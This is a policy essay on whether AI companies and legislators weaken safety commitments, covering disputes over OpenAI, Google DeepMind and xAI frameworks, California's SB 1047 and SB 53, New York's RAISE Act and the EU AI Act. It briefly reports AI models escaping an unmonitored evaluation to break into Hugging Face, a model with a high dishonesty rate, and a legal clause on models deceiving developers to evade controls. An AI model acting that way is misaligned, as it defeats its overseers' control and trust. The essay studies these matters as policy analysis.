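The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework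 "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed with him.

OpenAI's reading is at least sensible, because a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is less dangerous inside a company than one that can stay on task for days.

OpenAI's reply is weaker on the evidence about autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet it assumed the model lacked that capability. Its own system card contains some contrary evidence. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after "tens of hours of analysis". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous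 work.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to meet even the second condition. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now". The rule covers large-scale internal use, but the models escaped during an evaluation, so whether OpenAI broke it is another question of scope.

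Several experts told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to software flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws in the break-in might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer questions about this. In August it announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, was Critical.

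Of the three cases, this comes closest to one lapse leading to another. In February, OpenAI knew that its internal monitoring was inadequate and said it was speeding up improvements. On the stricter reading, it would have had to finish them before using the model widely inside the company, but the narrower reading removed that deadline. Five months later, a model escaped from a run that OpenAI was not monitoring. Improving monitoring sooner might have prevented this, but only if OpenAI had extended the monitoring to evaluations.

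OpenAI tightened its rules after the break-in rather than treating that failure as normal. In February, it had also promised to clarify the framework wording it called ambiguous in a future version. The current wording stays in force until that version appears.

### Seven days of Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro without the mode. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind had promised to assess risks again whenever a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

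Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind it had first appeared in Deep Think the week before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gallagher concludes that people seem to have used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

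Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) supports part of this. It reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode and found that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. But the average score on a set of AI research tasks had risen from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27. The model also almost always solved three tests of situational awareness (how well it understands its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. The old evaluation could not have shown these changes, so the spokesperson's first answer was not good enough.

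Whether Google broke its promise is less clear. The framework required an assessment but not its publication before release, and the spokesperson's second answer may be true. The model card does not give the test dates. It describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so Gallagher's suggestion that Deep Think was running on "an entirely new model" probably goes too far. Still, nobody outside Google could read the results until a week after the release. Google had already published a separate card for an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, dated 1 August 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

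In April, two months after critics objected to its reliance on an old evaluation, Google DeepMind rewrote the rule in a way that gave it more room to rely on such evaluations. Under version 3.1, a new version of a model needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and DeepMind believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 gave that possibility as the reason for the rule but did not make it a condition. The change log mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

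This looks like a disputed lapse followed by a looser rule, but the link is uncertain, and DeepMind has not connected the change to Deep Think. Version 3.0 already allowed DeepMind to skip steps if an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", so the new condition partly spells out an old exception. The same revision added regular checks for changes in capability, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as part of a clearer process.

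### Sixteen companies and the White House

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its records cannot be used to estimate how often companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted a broader count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government, including on outside testing, model weight security and public reporting.

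The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

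A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, can also mislead, because half the companies made no models that produce either. The study describes a single moment, so it cannot show whether compliance was improving or getting worse, or what the companies would have done without the commitments.

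The study helps explain why companies and critics disagree about wording. The two scorers initially disagreed in 24% of cases, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. If readers with no stake in the outcome disagree that often, a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex need not involve bad faith, though a company with a launch date has a reason to prefer the reading that is easier to meet.

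### When one miss lowers the next

A missed commitment is most likely to weaken later ones if the company's excuse would also cover later misses. Tests that seemed to explain why one damaged O-ring was safe also applied to the next damaged O-ring. xAI's reason would apply equally to any dishonest coding model, and Google's first answer would apply to any update built on an older model. OpenAI's reading exempts every model that is High in cybersecurity until someone shows that the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that.

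| Company | Disputed departure | What happened to the rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Released a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, against a limit of 50% | Unchanged four months later | A later model scored 49% |
| OpenAI | Lacked adequate safeguards against misbehaviour in internal use | Same text, with a narrower official reading | Critics questioned the same safeguard in July, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August |
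| Google | Released an upgrade a week before publishing new test results | A second condition added two months later | Full evaluation published with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

None of these sequences proves that the first event influenced the second. Commercial haste could have caused each lapse separately. For instance, Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding.

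The clearest example of a miss followed by a looser rule is still Anthropic's longer testing interval, which it adopted after testing three days late. Normalisation, where staff simply get used to being late, would produce the same order of events, but Anthropic instead admitted the miss and changed the rule openly.

A company that finds its own wording unclear can usually fix it with a sentence. xAI could have added an exception for coding models to its December framework, and OpenAI had ten months to write its second condition into the rule. Until the text is clarified, staff can settle the next case most easily by looking at what the company did last time.

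## Frontier AI bills in California and New York

In February 2026, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own safety framework, because California had just begun to penalise large AI developers that don't follow their frameworks. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Legislators in both states first tried to forbid the release of models that were too dangerous, but the laws they passed largely let companies decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

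### SB 1047, from first draft to veto

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to kill many people with a biological weapon. If so, the developer would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have needed strong security, a written safety protocol and the means to shut down every copy it controlled. It also could not have trained or released the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

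Legislators amended the bill several times before passing it in August. A late version appears in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. This version no longer included the certificate or the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator. The first draft's requirement of "reasonable assurance" that developers' protocols would prevent critical harm became a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The state could demand penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

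Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, whereas the first draft required outside audits only "as appropriate". Developers would also have had to be able to shut down every covered model rather than, as before, only those for which they could not rule out danger.

In a letter to the legislature that July, Anthropic had asked for several of the weaker provisions, including eliminating the Frontier Model Division and narrowing the scope for enforcement before any harm occurred. Meta opposed the whole bill. In a letter that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, a Meta vice president objected that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist".

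Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how risky their uses were, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### What California enacted instead

Just over three months later, Wiener introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls the law a "strategic shift" after the veto. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but does not forbid taking them.

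| Subject | SB 1047, first draft | SB 1047, late text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | The same, and also for most internal use | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Required unless the developer can rule out danger | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | "as appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors |
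| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of development costs without labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of the computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Damages | Available to people harmed | Available, including punitive damages | No provision |
| Scope | Over 10²⁶ calculations, or similar ability | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |

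SB 53's penalties are far smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which even the smallest company subject to its penalties earns in about 18 hours.

SB 53 has a narrower definition of an incident than SB 1047, and this matters more than its longer reporting deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which point the police would probably already know about it. SB 53 does cover one kind of warning sign, a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater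 risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would qualify, because it happened during a test of their hacking ability.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Before it passed, legislators removed outside audits and protections for whistleblowers. Bores said state labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. But the version that passed in June 2025 still included the rule that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The Senate passed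 it almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

New York's legislators traditionally send a bill to the governor only when the governor asks for it. This lets the governor wait until the end of the year and negotiate changes under the threat of a veto, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December. By then California had enacted SB 53, and she proposed replacing all of RAISE with a near copy of that law, as City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports.

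Her stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This has some merit, since "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge in advance, but if she had wanted only more precision, she could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

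On 19 December, Hochul signed the June text after agreeing with legislators on how to replace it. On 27 March, she signed the replacement, a bill that Gounardes had introduced in the New York State Senate (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | Replacement of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
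| Shutdown and outside audits | Neither required | Neither required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, with California's narrower definition of an incident |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability | Court orders, but no private lawsuits under the act | No court orders in the act, and still no private lawsuits |
| Scope | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
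| Regulator | Existing state bodies | A new office that developers pay for and that can make rules |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators won back some of what Hochul's proposal would have cut. Her draft used California's 15-day reporting deadline and required a report only once a company was certain an incident had occurred. The final law gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. It also requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law only requires them to describe how they "approach" risks.

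The change in scope favours companies that have raised a lot of money but have little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, spends half of it on training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year. The June text would have given it the same duties as OpenAI, whereas the final law does not require it to have a safety framework. It must still report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report them.

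### Dilution is different from erosion

Legislators who give up a clause to get a bill signed have broken no commitment, because a bill isn't binding until it becomes law. A company that drops its pause commitment, by contrast, takes back something that others may have relied on. The five tests fit legislative bargaining poorly because, for example, legislators aren't expected to produce new evidence about bioweapons before agreeing to a smaller fine.

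The replacement of RAISE comes closer to erosion, because Hochul signed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and signed its repeal three months later. But she and the legislature had agreed on the repeal before she signed the ban, so no one had reason to count on the ban. New York would provide a clearer case of erosion if it later extended its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days without evidence that the shorter deadline had caused problems.

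SB 53 looks weak next to SB 1047, but it tightened the law as it stood in 2024 by turning some voluntary promises into duties. A first draft can also contain demands that its sponsors expect to give up. The rejected SB 1047 may even have helped SB 53, much as an expensive camera made the mid-range one more popular in the experiment Volokh reports.

### The company writes its own rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using models internally, but the law does not specify how strong any safeguard must be.

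If a company promises a six-week trial with volunteers before it releases any model with advanced biological abilities, and then skips the trial, it has broken the law. A company that promised only to consider such a trial where appropriate could probably skip it legally. The law therefore gives outsiders more reason to believe firm promises, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Both effects may be modest because the maximum fine is $1 million, although a court judgment could damage a company's reputation far more than its finances.

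A company that already has a strict framework can rewrite it. Under California's law, a company that makes a "material modification" must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". New York's law uses almost the same words. Neither law defines "material" or says what a justification must contain, and no official has to approve the change. A company could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. Of the five tests in the second section, these laws require companies to meet only part of the last one, which is notice.

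Both states also have a rule that might do more. It forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that described a serious weakening as a clarification could violate this rule. The rule could matter a great deal, since Zhu found that companies' own accounts obscured most weakenings, but it would have to cover omissions and vague descriptions as well as false ones.

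SB 1047 also relied on protocols that companies wrote, but it limited the advantage of writing a weak one. The protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and the duty of reasonable care would have applied whatever the protocol said. The standard of care could still have weakened, however, because a court could consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers with similar models. If all of them had loosened their protocols together, each would still have compared well with the others, much as under the competitor clauses.

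### A second framework for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal compliance document separate from their main safety framework. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's official framework under SB 53, to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

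Companies have good reasons to keep their voluntary commitments separate from the document the law requires. Legal definitions of catastrophe differ from the companies' own, and a company may be more willing to try an ambitious safeguard if failure is not an offence. A single document might have pushed companies to delete every promise that no law required.

But because of the separation, the law largely does not cover the more ambitious promises. The legal document describes a top tier of cyber ability in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but does not repeat OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level. In it, OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. If OpenAI dropped the promise to halt, it might not have to publish a justification under SB 53, because its official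 framework would be unchanged. Similarly, whether Anthropic had a legal duty to justify dropping its pause commitment depends on whether its compliance framework contained that commitment.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics relied on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its new document in May, so a critic with the same complaint about a later model would first have to find an equivalent promise in that document. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework.

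The legal document covers more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in one respect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, but the legal document includes "harmful manipulation" because the EU's code of practice requires that category. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

### A ceiling or a foothold?

Supporters of a stronger law have to decide whether to accept a weak one first, which might keep later laws from being stronger. Once one state has a law, companies can ask every other state to copy it so that they face a single set of rules, and legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and three months later Hochul used it almost exactly that way.

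A weak law might instead make stronger rules easier to pass. It creates offices, deadlines and reports, and adding a duty to an existing law is easier than writing a new one. Officials who read incident reports may also find problems that nobody had noticed. Bores takes this view. After Hochul signed RAISE, he said that the negotiations had proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of frontier models and developers. New York's new office must suggest changes to the state's law every year from 2028, and it can already add reporting requirements without new legislation.

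There have since been some signs that the compromise could lead to stronger rules. In May 2026, five months after it, Gounardes introduced two more bills in the New York State Senate (2026). The first would make large developers hire an outside verifier each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. Until 2029 they could choose any verifier without a financial tie to them, and after that only one that the state had accredited. The verifier would also point out where a framework was too unclear to check, which would make vague promises less attractive. The second bill would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks, removing much of the advantage of writing a weak one.

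Both ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, which included outside audits and a standard beyond what the company itself had written. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that in September 2026 Hochul herself said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a requirement would bring back another part of SB 1047. It would probably need a new law, because the office's powers cover carrying out the existing act and asking for more information.

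However, proposals and remarks are easy to make, and neither of the May bills shows that New York will pass a stronger law. Enforcement is better evidence that the state takes the existing law seriously. In November, New York opened its register of large developers, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

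The idea has also spread to Illinois, where the legislature passed a bill in 2026 that New York's law helped to shape, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois' SB 315 as starting in 2027. The spread of similar laws is compatible with both the ceiling view and the foothold view, but the foothold view also requires later laws to be stricter than earlier ones. New York's final law is somewhat stricter than California's, but much weaker than the version New York's legislators passed before California acted.

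### Money and momentum

AI companies influenced these laws. City & State New York reports that developers won significant changes to SB 53 before it passed. After Hochul signed RAISE, the industry group Tech:NYC publicly thanked her. Campaign money has gone to both sides. In 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards.

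This is evidence of political power, but a political power slope also requires that winning one concession gave the companies more influence over the next. The veto of SB 1047 spared them the cost of audits and the risk of delayed releases. But their wealth came mostly from investors and customers, so they would probably have had ample money for lobbying even if Newsom had signed the bill. They also had different goals, since Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 and Meta wanted no bill at all.

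The laws that did pass may shift power the other way. New York charges large developers for the office that oversees them, and its attorney general has a new unit whose staff look for violations. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Each provision gives people outside company management more information and a larger say in future decisions.

Political momentum, in which legislators judge a lobby's strength by its latest win, does not fit the aftermath of the veto very well. Wiener returned with another bill within four months, and New York's legislators passed a ban on dangerous releases nine months after California's governor had rejected one. Momentum may still have affected what Wiener asked for, since SB 53 contained no such ban, but he could also have left it out in response to the governor's objections.

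Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting such laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed RAISE soon afterwards. When signing, she said that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI. The federal threat may have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor.

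Both state laws allow officials to let companies follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. This condition protects the reporting duty against a weaker federal rule, but it could not protect the duty against an act of Congress that overrode state law.

### What the votes can prove

Both legislatures had enough votes to pass the stronger bills. SB 1047 received 48 votes in California's 80-seat Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and New York's legislature had passed RAISE easily. In both states, the sponsors still needed the governor's agreement. A small change in what the governor would sign would therefore have mattered more than a small change in public or legislative opinion.

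Legislators never voted on all the versions side by side, so their votes do not show how they ranked them. Someone who voted for SB 53 preferred it to no law, but might have preferred SB 1047 to either. The votes also do not show whether any legislators resembled the purists in the first section, who prefer both extremes to the compromise.

Hochul's proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, which is stronger evidence of influence than any company's revisions have provided. But it doesn't show that SB 53 made New York's law weaker, because it's unknown what she would have done if California had passed nothing. She might have signed something closer to the June text, in which case SB 53 weakened New York's law. Or she might have vetoed the bill, as she did in December 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements that legislators had passed that June. In that case, New York has a law only because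 California passed a weak one.

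## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before California or New York had a law on frontier models. One part of the Act sets duties for companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Another part covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as a safety device in a machine. Several duties in the code were weaker in its third draft than in its first, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

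### Four versions of the code

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, chose independent experts to write the code. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code, or in some other way.

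The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, listed six risks that every company with such a model would have to assess. A month later, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five, because the experts had made automated AI research part of a broader risk, loss of human oversight. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, listed four.

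| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | Six | Five | Four | The same four, and a duty to look for others |
| Outside testing before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | An exception for models similar to safe ones | Required from November 2025, with more exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
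| Checking that the company follows its own framework | Yearly | Required | Removed | Restored |
| Publishing frameworks and reports on models | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, where necessary |

In March, the experts removed one risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, from the compulsory list and added it to the risks that companies could choose to assess, which also included privacy and child sexual abuse material. Their explanation did not mention discrimination by name. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is a condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination arguably does not meet that condition, since a less advanced model can also reject job applicants because of their race. The experts also argued that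 other laws and the Act's rules on AI systems would deal with the dropped risks better.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, called this a narrow interpretation, because the Act's recitals give harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. CDT's *Joint Letter* (2025), written with other civil society groups, added that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had picked. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) wrote that the draft "weakens crucial safeguards to no clear purpose". The experts' reading was defensible, because a recital helps to interpret a definition but cannot override it, though the definition itself mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* left discrimination off the compulsory list but told companies to look for other systemic risks,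 including those to fundamental rights.

### What companies objected to

Companies and their lawyers had complained from the start. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) noted that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Companies also thought there were too few qualified outside assessors, and worried about their trade secrets. In the third draft, the experts gave companies until November 2025 to find an assessor. A company that searched and found nobody suitable could go ahead without one, but had to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It could also turn down an assessor who would not protect confidential information.

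A company did not need an outside assessment for a model at least as safe as one already on the market. That exception could have allowed the chain of similar cases that Rizzo and Whitman describe, with each new model slightly more dangerous than the one before. The third draft prevented most of this by requiring that the new model not score higher than the old one on any relevant test.

The experts removed the check on whether a company follows its own framework because companies said it created paperwork without making anyone much safer. This was a serious loss. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, an outsider spotted the breach, and a regular internal check might have caught it first. The final code restored the check and also requires a change log that explains how and why a company has changed its framework.

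Other duties became stronger between drafts. The first draft said that testing after release "could include" access for independent researchers. The third draft required companies to give some researchers free access, including to versions of a model without certain safeguards. It also barred companies from retaliating against researchers who published their findings after giving the agreed notice. Manipulation stayed on the list of risks that companies had to address throughout, so OpenAI still had to address it after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

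The drafts bound nobody, so the cuts were dilution rather than erosion, like the amendments to the American bills. They also don't look much like a slippery slope. If each concession to industry had made the next one easier, the final code should have been weaker than the third draft. But the experts made concessions to companies in March and had reversed some of them by July, in response to critics. The main exception is the duty to publish, which became weaker in both the third draft and the final code.

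### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were already law, so they went through a different process. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that would simplify the Act and postpone these rules. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then agreed on a final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

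| Rules | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or guidance are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
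| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 for new models, a year later for older ones | No change | No change |

The delay therefore did not affect the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for new general-purpose models in August 2026, on the schedule described in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The omnibus made one small change to this part of the Act by removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of EU decision that puts a law into effect. The regulation's stated reason is that the codes have too little legal force to need such approval.

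The omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company can break the ban unintentionally if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office also gained wider powers, including inspections and daily penalties, over products such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model.

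Two other changes went the opposite way. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this knowledge. Most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

For some products, the delay will also last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling hiring software to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without complying. Under the original date, that software would have had to comply from the start.

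### Did missing standards make the delay unavoidable?

The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn general duties, such as managing risk, into specific procedures, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a new one in August. The first standard appeared in October 2026, two months after the rules would have started, and the rest were still unfinished. Many national governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

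Companies can comply without standards, though it is harder and more expensive. The regulation's stated reason for not keeping the original date is that the missing standards and authorities would raise costs too much, not that compliance would be impossible.

The EU could have made a different choice, as it did with the duties for general-purpose models. No standards existed for those duties either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The code of practice used instead was due in May 2025 and arrived in July, about three weeks before the duties began, but the EU kept the start date. It could do so partly because fines were not due to start for another year, which gave companies time to learn what the AI Office expected.

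The EU could have used the same arrangement for hiring software, starting the duties in 2026 and the fines later. The comparison isn't perfect, because only a few large companies make the most advanced models, while the high-risk rules also cover many small firms. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise people at a distance, currently need a certificate from an approved outside body. Companies cannot get one if no such body exists, but lawmakers could have postponed the rules for those systems and kept the date for the rest.

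The missing standards therefore made some relief hard to avoid, whatever lawmakers thought of the Act. They do not explain why the relief was a full sixteen-month delay for every listed use, which competition probably helps explain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points out that politicians presented the omnibus as "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness".

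The delay also undermined an earlier decision about the code. In March 2025 its drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, partly because the Act's rules on AI systems would cover it. Eight months later the Commission proposed to postpone many of those rules. Each decision had a reasonable argument for it, but the first relied on a protection that the second put off until December 2027. Two such decisions can be worse together than either is alone, even if neither caused the other, as in Rizzo and Whitman's example of the welfare and immigration votes. Data protection law still offers some protection against biased software, but a second omnibus, which was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, would amend that law too (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

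### Does one delay lead to another?

The usual objections to a delay are that it makes another more likely and that reopening a law exposes the rest of it to attack. Lawmakers addressed the first objection in the regulation, which says the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays".

One delay can lead to another by changing what companies expect. Suppose preparing for the rules on time costs a company €1 million. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to rush and pays €1.3 million. If it waits and lawmakers postpone the rules again, it pays only €800,000 because it can follow finished standards. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of another delay is above 60%. In 2024, few companies would have thought a delay that likely, but more might after seeing one. And if many companies are unprepared in 2027, lawmakers will have a stronger reason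 to postpone the rules again. This would be a slippery slope even if nobody's opinion of the rules had changed.

Whether there is a second delay probably depends mostly on whether the standards are ready. If they are still missing in late 2027, the argument for the first delay will support a second equally well. The missing standards would then have contributed to both delays, so it would be hard to tell how much the first delay contributed to the second.

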